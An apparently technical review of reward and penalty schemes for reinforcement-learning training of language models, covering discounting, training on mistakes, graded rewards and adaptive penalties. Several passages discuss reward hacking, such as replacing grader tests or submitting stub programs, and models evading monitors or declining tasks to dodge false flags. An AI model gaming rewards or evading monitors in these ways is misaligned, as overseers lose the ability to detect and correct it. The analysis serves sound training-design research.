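Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted shorter reasoning without more wrong answers. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each reasoning token before it. If $p$ is the probability of success and $L$ the average length of successful outputs, then for $\gamma$ close to 1 the average reward is approximately

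$$p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

The success rate matters most, and length mainly decides between policies that succeed equally often. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, discounting with some $\gamma$ close to 1 picks the shortest of the most successful ones.

If the discount factor $\gamma$ is too low, a policy that gives shorter answers but fails more often can earn a higher discounted reward. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems in 4,000 tokens and another solves 70% in 1,000. With $\gamma=0.99999$, their discounted rewards are 0.86 and 0.69. With $\gamma=0.9999$, they are 0.60 and 0.63, so training favours the less accurate policy. How high $\gamma$ must be to avoid this depends on the problem and on what the model can learn.

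Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting, but the two affect quitting differently. Discounting shrinks the reward for success and leaves a failure at 0, so a long attempt with any chance of success still earns more on average than giving up. A penalty per step also applies to failures and can push the average below 0. Discounting is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants short outputs without early quitting.

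In experiments using GRPO on mathematics problems, discounting substantially shortened the answers while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. The discount applied only to the reasoning tokens and only to the reward for correctness, not to the format reward. Shorter outputs therefore don't in themselves show that a model has given up. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* also reports shorter outputs and better results from a negative reward for unfinished answers when the length limit was generous. In the molecule-design experiments, by contrast, a penalty of 0.001 per tool call was reported to make the model avoid its tools unless the designers phased it in. All three studies penalized legitimate work, and none tested a penalty for off-task conduct.

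If a monitor checks every action, a penalty for off-task conduct can make long tasks not worth attempting, even when the monitor seems accurate on single actions. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate actions, and one flag gives the whole run a reward of $-P$. An honest run of 20 steps then has a 9.5% chance of a false flag, and a run of 100 steps has a 39% chance. At a solve rate of 5%, the largest penalty that still makes an honest attempt worthwhile is 0.47 for the shorter run and 0.08 for the longer one. Penalising only the flagged action's tokens, as the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes for invalid tool calls, keeps one mistaken flag from cancelling the reward for the rest of the run.

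## How each scheme shapes exploration

Exploration here means the variety of a model's in-bounds attempts at a task. An update can reinforce only what the model has sampled, so training works better if these attempts stay varied. If the model always takes the same approach to a problem and that approach fails, every output in the group earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

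Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, measures whether variety in the model's outputs is useful. If a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its Pass@1 is 30% and its Pass@8 is 94%. If training raises one rate to 90% and drops the other to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% but Pass@8 falls to 50%.

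Neither entropy nor Pass@k exactly measures variety among on-task outputs. Entropy also rises when a model starts writing gibberish, and Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model solves it in one way or several. Puri and colleagues counted distinct programs directly by comparing their syntax trees. They found an average of 2.09 different programs per set of answers from a model trained to give one program at a time, compared with 2.98 from a model trained to list several different answers in one output.

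### What one update does to one token

The model gives every possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it samples token $y$ in an output with advantage $A$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the score of each token $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v = \begin{cases} \eta A\,(1-\pi_y) & v = y \\ -\eta A\,\pi_v & v \neq y \end{cases}$$

A positive advantage shifts probability from the other tokens to the sampled one, and a negative advantage does the reverse. The table shows the effect of one such update, with $\eta = 0.5$ and an advantage of +1 or −1, on a choice between four tokens.

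| Update | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.14 |
| Reward A | 59% | 24% | 13% | 4% | 1.05 |
| Reward B | 39% | 42% | 14% | 5% | 1.15 |
| Penalise A | 41% | 37% | 17% | 5% | 1.19 |
| Penalise B | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 1.06 |

A negative update can increase or reduce the variety of a model's outputs, depending on which token it penalises. Penalising the most likely token spreads its probability out, while penalising the second most likely sends most of the lost probability to the most likely one and lowers entropy. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, note that these effects cancel if every token the model samples gets the same advantage, so average entropy stays the same to a first approximation.

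The table also shows that a penalty shifts much probability to the correct token only if the model already assigned that token a high probability. If D is correct, penalising A raises D's probability only from 5% to 5.4%, and penalising B lowers it to 4.8%.

The factor $1-\pi_y$ partly protects the sound parts of a wrong solution. A token with a probability of 99% gets a push of size 0.01, while one with a probability of 50% gets 0.5. Zhu and colleagues argue that training on mistakes therefore leaves grammar and other well-established patterns mostly intact.

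### Training only on mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of training on correct and incorrect outputs separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight outputs per problem. One run updated the model only on correct outputs, each with a reward of +1, and another only on incorrect outputs, each with a reward of −1. They compared both with PPO and GRPO, which use all outputs. The experiment concerns wrong answers, not off-task outputs.

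To measure Pass@k, they sampled $n$ outputs for each test problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. This is less noisy than drawing only $k$ outputs. With 256 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows on the MATH test set.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
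| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Correct outputs only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect outputs only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |

The model trained only on incorrect outputs, which never received a positive reward, gained almost as much at Pass@1 as the others and lost nothing at Pass@256. Training only on correct outputs improved Pass@1 but led to worse results than the untrained model's at larger $k$. Zhu and colleagues report this crossover at $k$ above 8, though their own figures for MATH show it by $k=4$. Entropy stayed near the untrained model's level when training used only incorrect outputs, dropped quickly when it used only correct ones, and declined more gradually with PPO and GRPO.

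The AIME 2025 results are in the same direction, but the competition has only 30 problems. At Pass@256, the model trained on mistakes solved 53.3% of them and the untrained model solved 46.7%, a difference of two problems.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Training on incorrect outputs alone brought it to 94.0 at Pass@1 and 98.0 at Pass@64 on MATH. GRPO reached 93.9 and 98.2, and the original model with thinking switched on scored 94.5 and 97.8. Training on correct outputs alone didn't improve the model. Suppressing bad answers was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

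The large difference between the two runs is surprising. Training on correct outputs uses rewards of 1 and 0 without a baseline, and training on incorrect ones uses 0 and −1. Each reward is 1 lower in the second scheme, but subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, apart from details of how the loss averages over tokens. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how individual updates vary around that average.

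One likely cause is luck in sampling. Suppose a model solves a problem in two equally good ways, each half the time. Training on correct outputs reinforces whichever way the model happens to sample, and over many steps one way can displace the other. Training on mistakes has no effect in this case because the model makes none. This explanation is an inference, but it fits another measurement by Zhu and colleagues, who found that the share of training problems with all eight outputs correct rose fastest in the run that used only correct outputs. Zhu and colleagues also made several clipped updates from each batch, which can break the equivalence too.

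### What this implies for a reward of zero

GRPO gives wrong answers a negative advantage even when they earn 0, so a zero scheme already trains on mistakes, and the experiment is weaker evidence for negative rewards than it appears. Outputs lose variety when right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and there is no baseline, because training then ignores mistakes.

A penalty for off-task outputs can remove some of this benefit. In the earlier group of eight, an off-task reward of −1 raised the advantage of an honest wrong answer to 0, so the update no longer pushed the model away from it. A reward of −5 made the advantage positive, so the update reinforced the wrong answer. If Zhu and colleagues are right that pushing the model away from wrong answers preserves variety, heavy penalties for off-task outputs should narrow the search. This prediction still needs experimental testing.

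### How far the result extends

*EAPO* (2026) repeated the comparison on open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B. It reports that training on positive samples alone made entropy drop rapidly and answers get shorter, while training on negative samples alone kept entropy higher and made answers longer. The questions are quite different from school mathematics, but the model is still from the Qwen family.

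There is less evidence from other model families. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained OLMo, Llama and Qwen models to recall facts. A method that used only the model's own correct answers brought small gains on Qwen and OLMo and was most brittle on Llama, while reinforcement learning with both positive and negative feedback improved all three. These results support using negative feedback, but they measure accuracy rather than variety. Qwen2.5 may also have seen problems from popular mathematics tests in its original training data. If so, probability taken from its wrong answers would be unusually likely to move to correct ones.

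Training on mistakes alone also seems to work only for a limited number of updates. Zhu and colleagues report a noticeable decline after hundreds of updates, which did not occur when they kept a small weight on correct outputs.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, suggest a reason. When every output in a group fails, penalising them all says nothing about where the probability should go, and the model may simply move on to new failures. Their method ignores outputs that pass the verifier and gives each failing output a penalty of weight

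$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

Here $c$ of the $G$ outputs in the group passed, $\Delta$ is the change in the failing output's log-probability relative to a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the penalty fades. The weight starts at 0.25 if two of eight outputs passed, and is 0 if none did. Once training has made the output so much rarer that $\beta\Delta$ is −3, less than a tenth of the original weight remains.

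The method is designed for verifiers that can catch errors but can't confirm success, such as a few public tests for a program. For Qwen3-4B, about 21% of the programs that passed such tests on the CodeContests benchmark were wrong, as were about 65% on TACO. Ordinary GRPO rewards these wrong programs. The new method raised Qwen3-4B's average Pass@16 over five benchmarks from 46.9 to 52.9, while GRPO reached 48.9. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the average from 44.9 to 52.1, while GRPO reached 48.3.

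Most of these failures were wrong answers, though the logic puzzles also had a format check. Part of the gain may come from no longer rewarding wrong programs that pass, rather than from exploration. The result still matters for hacks that a monitor misses, because those also look like successes. A designer who distrusts the verifier's passes could use only its rejections.

Giving no weight to groups where every output fails is in tension with the earlier argument that a penalty is most useful in those groups. The two have different aims. If a group contains two hacks and six honest failures, a penalty can move probability from hacking to honest work, but it can't teach the model how to solve the problem.

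### Correct answers that training never sees

Even updates that raise the total probability of correct answers can make some of them rarer. Plyusov and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model where each possible answer is a single choice. The score of an answer $i$ that the model didn't sample changes by

$$\Delta z_i = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,p_i\,\big(R_c P_{\text{pos}} + R_w P_{\text{neg}}\big)$$

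where $N$ is the number of samples, $p_i$ the answer's probability, and $P_{\text{pos}}$ and $P_{\text{neg}}$ the total probabilities of the distinct correct and wrong answers in the sample. $R_c$ and $R_w$ are their rewards. Suppose the sampled correct answers have a total probability of 0.2 and the sampled wrong ones 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0, the bracket is 0.2, so every unsampled answer loses score, including correct ones. With rewards of 1 and −1 it is −0.3, so they all gain.

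In this simplified setting, making the off-task reward negative instead of zero helps exploration. But GRPO's normalisation would cancel the difference between these two pairs of rewards, as it does for any group with only two reward values.

How often training overlooks a rare solution depends on the size of the group. If correct answers have a total probability $\mu$ and a rare kind of correct answer has probability $\tau$, a group has mixed results but misses the rare kind with probability

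$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Suppose an output is correct with probability $\mu=0.5$, including a probability of $\tau=0.05$ that it is a rare correct solution. The chance that a group produces an update but contains no rare solution is then 45% with two outputs per group, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Medium-sized groups carry the most risk because they usually produce an update but often miss rare solutions. In training, groups of eight gave better Pass@1 than groups of two but worse Pass@256, though that comparison involved ordinary correct and wrong answers rather than off-task outputs.

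Penalising a wrong answer can also make a similar correct one less likely. If two solutions share their first ten steps and only one ends correctly, penalising the other also penalises all ten shared steps. When the group also contains the correct solution, its positive advantage offsets this. When it doesn't, the factor $1-\pi_y$ shrinks the penalty on steps the model is sure of but much less on uncertain ones, which may be the steps the correct solution depends on. This follows from the update rule, but the experiments described here don't measure it.

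### Zero reward or screening for overlong outputs

Wang and colleagues directly compare zero reward and screening for answers that exceed the length limit, one kind of off-task output. In their runs with a two-billion-parameter model, about 30% of outputs reached the limit. One treatment gave these outputs a reward of 0 and trained on them. The other counted them as 0 in the group's average but left them out of the update, the same compromise that *EasyPPO*'s results suggested for GRPO.

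When samples came from the model's full distribution, zero reward and screening had practically the same effect on entropy. But many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, to avoid gibberish, and then train as though any token could have appeared. With that kind of sampling, zero reward raised entropy and screening lowered it.

When the sampler draws only from the model's most probable tokens, a negative average advantage over the sampled tokens makes training shift probability towards tokens that are never drawn. A positive average has the opposite effect. Long outputs count for more in this average because they contain more tokens.

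In a group with two correct outputs of 500 tokens and two that hit a limit of 2,000, the correct ones have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5, before any division by the standard deviation. If the outputs that hit the limit get zero reward, the average advantage over all tokens is −0.3. With screening, only the correct outputs remain and the average is +0.5.

Higher entropy didn't help here. It kept climbing over 100 steps until it exploded, which didn't happen with exact sampling. When a nine-billion-parameter model was trained with zero reward for truncated outputs and a penalty on long finished ones, two corrections for the mismatch raised accuracy on held-out problems by 8.2 and 8.8 points after ten steps. A rise in entropy after a change of reward scheme may therefore come from the sampler rather than better exploration. By the same arithmetic, a larger penalty on long off-task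 outputs should raise entropy further, while a penalty on very short ones, such as a program that skips the tests, could lower it.

### Penalties for bad format and failed code

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a strict format rule can ruin training. The models had previously learned only to predict text. The usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. A second version gave −1 to any output that broke a format rule, such as the requirement to put the final answer in a \boxed{} command.

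Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the format poorly, produced longer and longer outputs without getting better at the problems, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start but still did worse later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter.

These are off-task outputs in the ordinary sense, but the comparison is between a penalty and no format rule at all. A zero scheme might have done much of the same harm. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct answers, only one of them in a box, and five wrong answers, one of them in a box. GRPO gives these advantages:

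| Output | Number | No format rule | Unboxed earns 0 | Unboxed earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 | +1.29 | +2.65 | +2.33 |
| Correct, unboxed | 2 | +1.29 | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| Wrong, boxed | 1 | −0.77 | −0.38 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, unboxed | 4 | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.54 |

Both rules make the unboxed correct answers less likely. The combined advantage of the three correct answers falls from 3.87 to 1.89 with a reward of 0 and to 1.26 with −1. The −1 penalty also reinforces a wrong answer because it is boxed. This would be consistent with Llama having optimized for the format without learning to answer correctly, though the paper doesn't report advantages.

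A similar collapse can happen without any penalty. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on problems that were too hard for it, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no format rule, its outputs also grew longer without becoming more accurate. In both cases, correct work rarely earned a reward. On suitable problems, plain rewards of 1 and 0 increased exploration. Mistral-Small-24B gained between 13 and 30 points over its untrained version at every $k$ they tested up to 128, so the losses that Zhu and colleagues saw with GRPO at large $k$ aren't universal.

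*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) tested a milder penalty on models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and in one experiment any response containing code that failed to run lost a further 0.5. Failing code is closer to an honest failure than to off-task conduct, since nothing forbids it. The penalty did not improve the performance of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suspect that it encouraged overly simple code, which rarely crashes but can't solve hard problems, though they didn't measure the code's complexity.

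Failed code may be a useful step. The system returns the error message to the model, and in one example the model uses it to repair the program and reach the right answer. The share of code that ran without errors rose during training even without a penalty for errors.

*CodeDance* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images by writing code, also subtracts 0.5 for failed code, but does so for each failed turn. It reports that this helps prevent entropy collapse. Apart from the different task, the result is probably better because the penalty falls mainly on the faulty turn and the turns leading up to it, instead of on the whole response.

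### When a penalty narrows the search

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Penalising a wrong answer moves probability to other answers to the same problem, while penalising a feature such as a crash or a missing box discourages every approach that tends to produce it, including approaches that work.

Suppose a model can write long or short programs for a hard problem. Long programs solve it 10% of the time and crash 50% of the time, while short ones solve it 1% and crash 5%. A program that crashes never solves the problem. The table gives the average reward for each approach when a solution earns 1 and a failure 0. The crash penalty of 0.25 is equivalent to ToRL's 0.5 because the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is twice as large in ToRL.

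| Treatment of crashes | Long programs | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 subtracted | −0.025 | −0.003 |
| Screening | 0.20 | 0.011 |

The penalty makes short programs the better choice, though they succeed a tenth as often. In general, if approach A succeeds with probability $q_A$ and has the penalised feature with probability $c_A$, and B is the safer but less successful approach, subtracting $s$ reverses their order when

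$$s > \frac{R\,(q_A - q_B)}{c_A - c_B}$$

with $R$ the difference in reward between success and failure. Here the threshold is 0.2. For a stronger model whose long and short programs succeed 45% and 5% of the time, with the same crash rates, it is about 0.89. A weak model is therefore more vulnerable to the same penalty. A strong one also gains more from penalties on wrong answers, because its next choice is more likely to be right.

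A reward of 0 does no harm in this example, because the programs that crash would have earned nothing anyway. It becomes harmful when successful outputs have the fault, as with correct answers written outside the answer box. In that case it is better to accept any answer the verifier can read, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues recommend. Screening favours the riskier approach, because it removes many of that approach's failures from the average.

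Experiments have measured the entropy and Pass@k results for wrong answers, the collapse under a strict format rule, and the lack of benefit from ToRL's penalty. The explanation connecting these results is an inference. A direct test would be to train both a weak and a strong model, scoring the same malformed outputs 0 in one run and −1 in another, and compare Pass@k.

If no honest approach has the penalised feature, $c_A$ and $c_B$ are both 0 and no penalty can change the order of A and B. Replacing the grader's tests is one such feature, as long as the monitor doesn't flag ambitious programs by mistake. Endless repetition is another. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added one deliberately repetitive output to each group as a negative example while training three Qwen3 models. Repetition fell much faster than in ordinary training, and scores on general benchmarks stayed competitive.

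## Graded and uneven reward schemes

Some reward schemes grade failures by severity instead of giving every bad output the same reward. Others change the penalty during training, and still others give successes and failures different weights in the update.

### Ladders of outcomes

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an early graded reward scheme to train models to write programs. A program that doesn't compile earns −1, one that crashes earns −0.6, one that runs but fails a test earns −0.3, and one that passes every test earns 1. The three negative rewards are for failed attempts at the task rather than off-task outputs. Grading these failures is meant to help when no program in a batch works, since a program that runs is usually closer to a solution than one that doesn't compile. CodeRL reported the best results of its time on APPS, a set of programming problems, but it also used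 a critic and a repair step, so it is unclear how much the graded rewards contributed.

The turn rewards in *Knowledge is Not Enough* are a current example of a graded scheme for tool use. The lowest level covers off-task outputs, since malformed calls and calls to nonexistent tools earn less than well-formed calls that fail.

A ladder can pay a model for reaching a rung without getting any closer to a solution. Suppose that on a hard exercise, 2% of a model's serious attempts pass, 30% fail a test, 50% crash and 18% don't compile. On CodeRL's ladder, they average −0.55. A program that prints 0 and exits solves nothing, but it always runs, so it earns −0.3. If this stub earns $r_s$ and serious attempts that fail earn $\bar{r}_F$ on average, a serious attempt is the better choice only when the solve rate $p$ satisfies

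$$p > \frac{r_s - \bar{r}_F}{1 - \bar{r}_F}$$

Here the threshold is about 18%. With rewards of 1 and 0, any solve rate above zero would be enough.

Reducing the penalties to −0.03, −0.06 and −0.1 brings the threshold under 3%, but GRPO undoes this when every attempt fails. In a group of eight with two stubs, two serious programs that fail a test, three that crash and one that doesn't compile, the stubs get an advantage of +0.85 and the crashing programs −0.43 with either set of values. The risk isn't only theoretical, since two of the degenerate runs that Wong and colleagues report used partial credit for tests passed.

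A floor under the baseline would help here too. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes *CoRPO* as subtracting either the group's mean or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. With a floor of 0, the stubs in this group would get −0.3 after the subtraction, so training would no longer reinforce them.

A caught hack needs its own rung, below −1. On CodeRL's ladder, a reward of 0 would put it above every honest failure.

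### Penalties that adjust themselves

Choosing the size of a penalty in advance is difficult, so some designers choose an acceptable rate of violations instead and let the penalty follow from it. The training reward is $R - \lambda$ for a flagged output and $R$ for any other. After each step, the system compares the share of flagged outputs $v$ with the limit $v_{\max}$ and adjusts $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(v - v_{\max})\big)$$

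The penalty $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. It rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then adjusted the weight on harm according to the average harm score. They report that this balanced helpfulness and harm better than fixed weights did. Their experiment dealt with harmful answers, not off-task outputs. Beigi and colleagues' adjustable penalty follows the same principle.

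The multiplier reacts only after violations appear. In one of the run_tests() experiments, hacking rose from a few outputs at step 50 to about 20% at step 100. If it had risen steadily, with a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, a limit of 2% and $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty would have reached only about 1.8 by step 100, below the roughly 3.33 at which hacking stops being worthwhile on exercises the model can't solve. If hacking had stopped completely at step 100, the penalty would have taken another 180 steps to return to zero. A larger $\alpha$ shortens both delays but makes the penalty swing more.

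False positives cause a worse problem. The Qwen3 235B judge flags 3.5% of legitimate outputs, so an honest model would exceed a 2% limit on flagged outputs, and the penalty would keep rising. At a solve rate of 5%, honest attempts earn a negative reward on average once the penalty passes 1.43, which takes about 190 steps. The model can then meet the limit by declining about 43% of its tasks, because the judge never flags a refusal. The limit therefore has to be higher than the false-positive rate.

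When a model evades its monitor, hacking can increase without raising the penalty, because the measured rate stays within the limit. If detection drops from 90% to 10% of hacks, and there are no false positives, a 2% limit on flagged outputs allows hacks in up to 20% of all outputs.

### Penalties discovered during training

A Lagrange multiplier changes the size of a penalty but not the behaviour it applies to. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep each penalty at 0.5 and change the list of penalised behaviours instead. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks that no program can check: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The main reward $r_{\text{RM}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, and the full reward is

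$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of active penalties at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the output shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent outputs, two from each of 16 prompts, and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It proposes at most one new penalty, supported by examples from at least two prompts. A smaller judge model checks every training output against the list of penalties. The system drops a penalty once sampled outputs stop triggering it.

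The table compares this method with training on the reward model alone. The scores come from separate benchmarks, and the last column averages checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Training | Best score | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
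| Creative writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". GLM 5.2 both assigned the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured the model trained with penalties, but a different judge, Kimi-K3, found a similar gap late in training (4.05 against 3.59).

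Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the penalised habits. They then trained a new model on the reward alone. This model still learned to game the reward, mostly through different habits. The result supports updating the penalties during training, although the main comparison doesn't separate the benefit of updating them from the benefit of having penalties at all.

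Most of these habits aren't off-task. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a fault only when most replies do it. The method is also poorly suited to rare, serious misconduct. If a behaviour appears independently in 10% of outputs, the 32 samples contain examples from two prompts about 84% of the time. This falls to 13% if the behaviour appears in 2% of outputs, and to about one check in 2,000 if it appears in one output in a thousand. The method would probably miss an agent that seldom breaks into a system, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent a behaviour before it shows up in the outputs.

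The fixed weight may also need tuning for each task. Late in training with penalties, the reward model's average score was 0.92 in counselling and 10.93 in creative writing. The effect of subtracting 0.5 depends on how much scores vary within a group, which can differ greatly between reward models.

### Different weights for successes and failures

A designer can also keep the rewards simple and change how strongly each kind of output affects the update. After an experiment that trained only on mistakes, Zhu and colleagues added correct answers back at a tenth of the weight, a method called Weighted-REINFORCE. *AGPO* (2026) points out that this amounts to a reward of 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

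The small positive weight seems to combine the strengths of the two approaches. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.6 at Pass@1 on MATH, equal to PPO, and 96.7 at Pass@256, just below the 96.9 from training only on mistakes. The model also avoided the late decline seen when training only on mistakes.

These weights work only without GRPO's normalisation, which would make 0.1 and −1 equivalent to 1 and 0. Even without it, the average reward at a solve rate of $\rho$ is $1.1\rho - 1$, which rises with $\rho$ as it does with ordinary rewards. The benefit must therefore come from how individual updates behave rather than from a different goal. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that GRPO's own weighting does change the goal, to roughly $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$, which gives very hard and very easy problems more influence than under plain averaging.

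Decugis and colleagues tested uneven weights for successes and failures on competitive programming, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Malformed and wrong answers both counted as failures. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse, because correct solutions resemble one another. Extra weight on failures brought quick early gains, but the reward later degraded and Pass@100 fell.

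They attribute that decline to how little the failures have in common. When training pushes against many unrelated mistakes, most of the individual corrections cancel out, leaving mainly a general push away from text that isn't code. In the smaller model, up to 90% of the change in the weights was in the output layer. Weighting failures more heavily may therefore keep training a model to stay within the format long after it has learned to do so.

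The FADE method adjusts the weighting according to the model's recent entropy and solve rates. It reached its best Pass@1 score earlier than the best fixed weighting did, by 20,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger one.

### Why reused data makes penalties dangerous

Generating outputs is expensive, so developers often train on the same ones several times or use outputs from an older version of the model. This makes negative rewards riskier. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write the objective for stored outputs with rewards of 1 and −1 as

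$$\sum_{y \in T^+} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \in T^-} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

Here $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the good and bad outputs, $\mu(y)$ is an output's probability under the model that generated it, and $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the current model. The first sum has an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1, so $\log \pi(y)$ can't exceed 0. The second part has no upper limit, since cutting a bad output's probability from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to $-\log \pi(y)$, and each further hundredfold cut adds another 4.6.

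Training on fresh samples avoids this because a model rarely samples an output it has almost stopped producing. The table treats each output as a single choice and shows how strongly a reward of −1 pushes against a bad output, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Current probability | Push each time a stored copy appears | Average push per fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
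| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

As training succeeds, the push to make a good output more likely shrinks towards zero, while the push to make a stored bad output less likely grows towards its full size. Because outputs share parameters, this growing push eventually damages other outputs too.

In tests on school mathematics, Llama 3 8B trained with plain REINFORCE improved at first, but by the end most of its outputs lacked the required phrase "The answer is". *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem when generation and training run in parallel. The advantages in a group of outputs still sum to zero, but good and bad outputs can enter the loss at different scales, so their contributions no longer balance.

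*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the baseline slightly, which gives successes more weight and failures less. The team trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics with rewards of 1 and −1, updating the model that generated the outputs only once every 250 steps. All seven Llama 8B runs collapsed when the baseline was the group's mean reward. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable, while raising it above the mean made training collapse sooner.

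A similar result provably holds for a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. If the baseline is below the average reward of the stored outputs, training improves on the model that wrote them, and the trained model can still choose among several answers. If the baseline equals the average, the trained model typically chooses only one. In a simulation with 100 choices and an average reward of 0.54, the final policy kept many choices when the baseline was below 0.54 but only one when it reached 0.54. A very low baseline makes learning much slower.

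Lowering the baseline also adds some imitation of the stored outputs, as both Le Roux and colleagues and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explain. This keeps the model close to its data but limits what it can learn. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested asymmetric REINFORCE on stale data. The method averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but scored lower than GRPO on the hardest ones, including AIME 2025 (14.2 against 18.5).

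Le Roux and colleagues keep good outputs at full weight and multiply the push against each bad output by $\min(1, \pi(y)/\mu(y))$, where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $\mu(y)$ is its probability when the model generated it. Once a bad output has become a hundred times less likely, the push against it is scaled down to a hundredth. This prevents the runaway effect without discarding bad outputs. PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, prevents the effect more bluntly by cutting off the push after a token's probability has fallen by a set fraction, often a fifth.

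With the taper, accuracy was highest when correct answers carried only 10–20% of the total weight. This seems to contradict the advice to favour successes. The table compares the weights for stored or fresh data in which half the answers are correct.

| Method | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer | Share of weight on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-REINFORCE, fresh data | 0.1 | −1 | 9% |
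| Asymmetric REINFORCE, reused data | 1.1 | −0.9 | 55% |
| Tapered REINFORCE, reused data | 0.3 | −1.7 | 15% |

The likely explanation is that training can safely put most of the weight on failures as long as the push against each one fades. Fresh sampling and the taper both make it fade, while a lower baseline only partly compensates when it doesn't.

These experiments mostly concern wrong answers, but the same mathematics applies to stored hacks. Le Roux and colleagues note that without a taper, fully guaranteeing stability generally requires a baseline as low as the lowest reward. If a success earns 1, an honest failure 0 and a hack −5, the baseline would have to be −5. Successes would then have a weight of 6, honest failures 5 and hacks 0, so the model would imitate its honest failures almost as much as its successes. If hacks earned 0 instead, the baseline could be 0, and only successes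 would have any weight. A developer who reuses data therefore needs either a taper or a small penalty.

### What the designer has to measure

How much less reward a caught hack should get than an honest failure depends on the monitor's detection and false-positive rates, the model's solve rate, and whether the model can opt out for a reward of 0. Designers can measure the detection rate only on known hacks, such as examples they plant among the outputs, and they have to repeat the test as the model changes.

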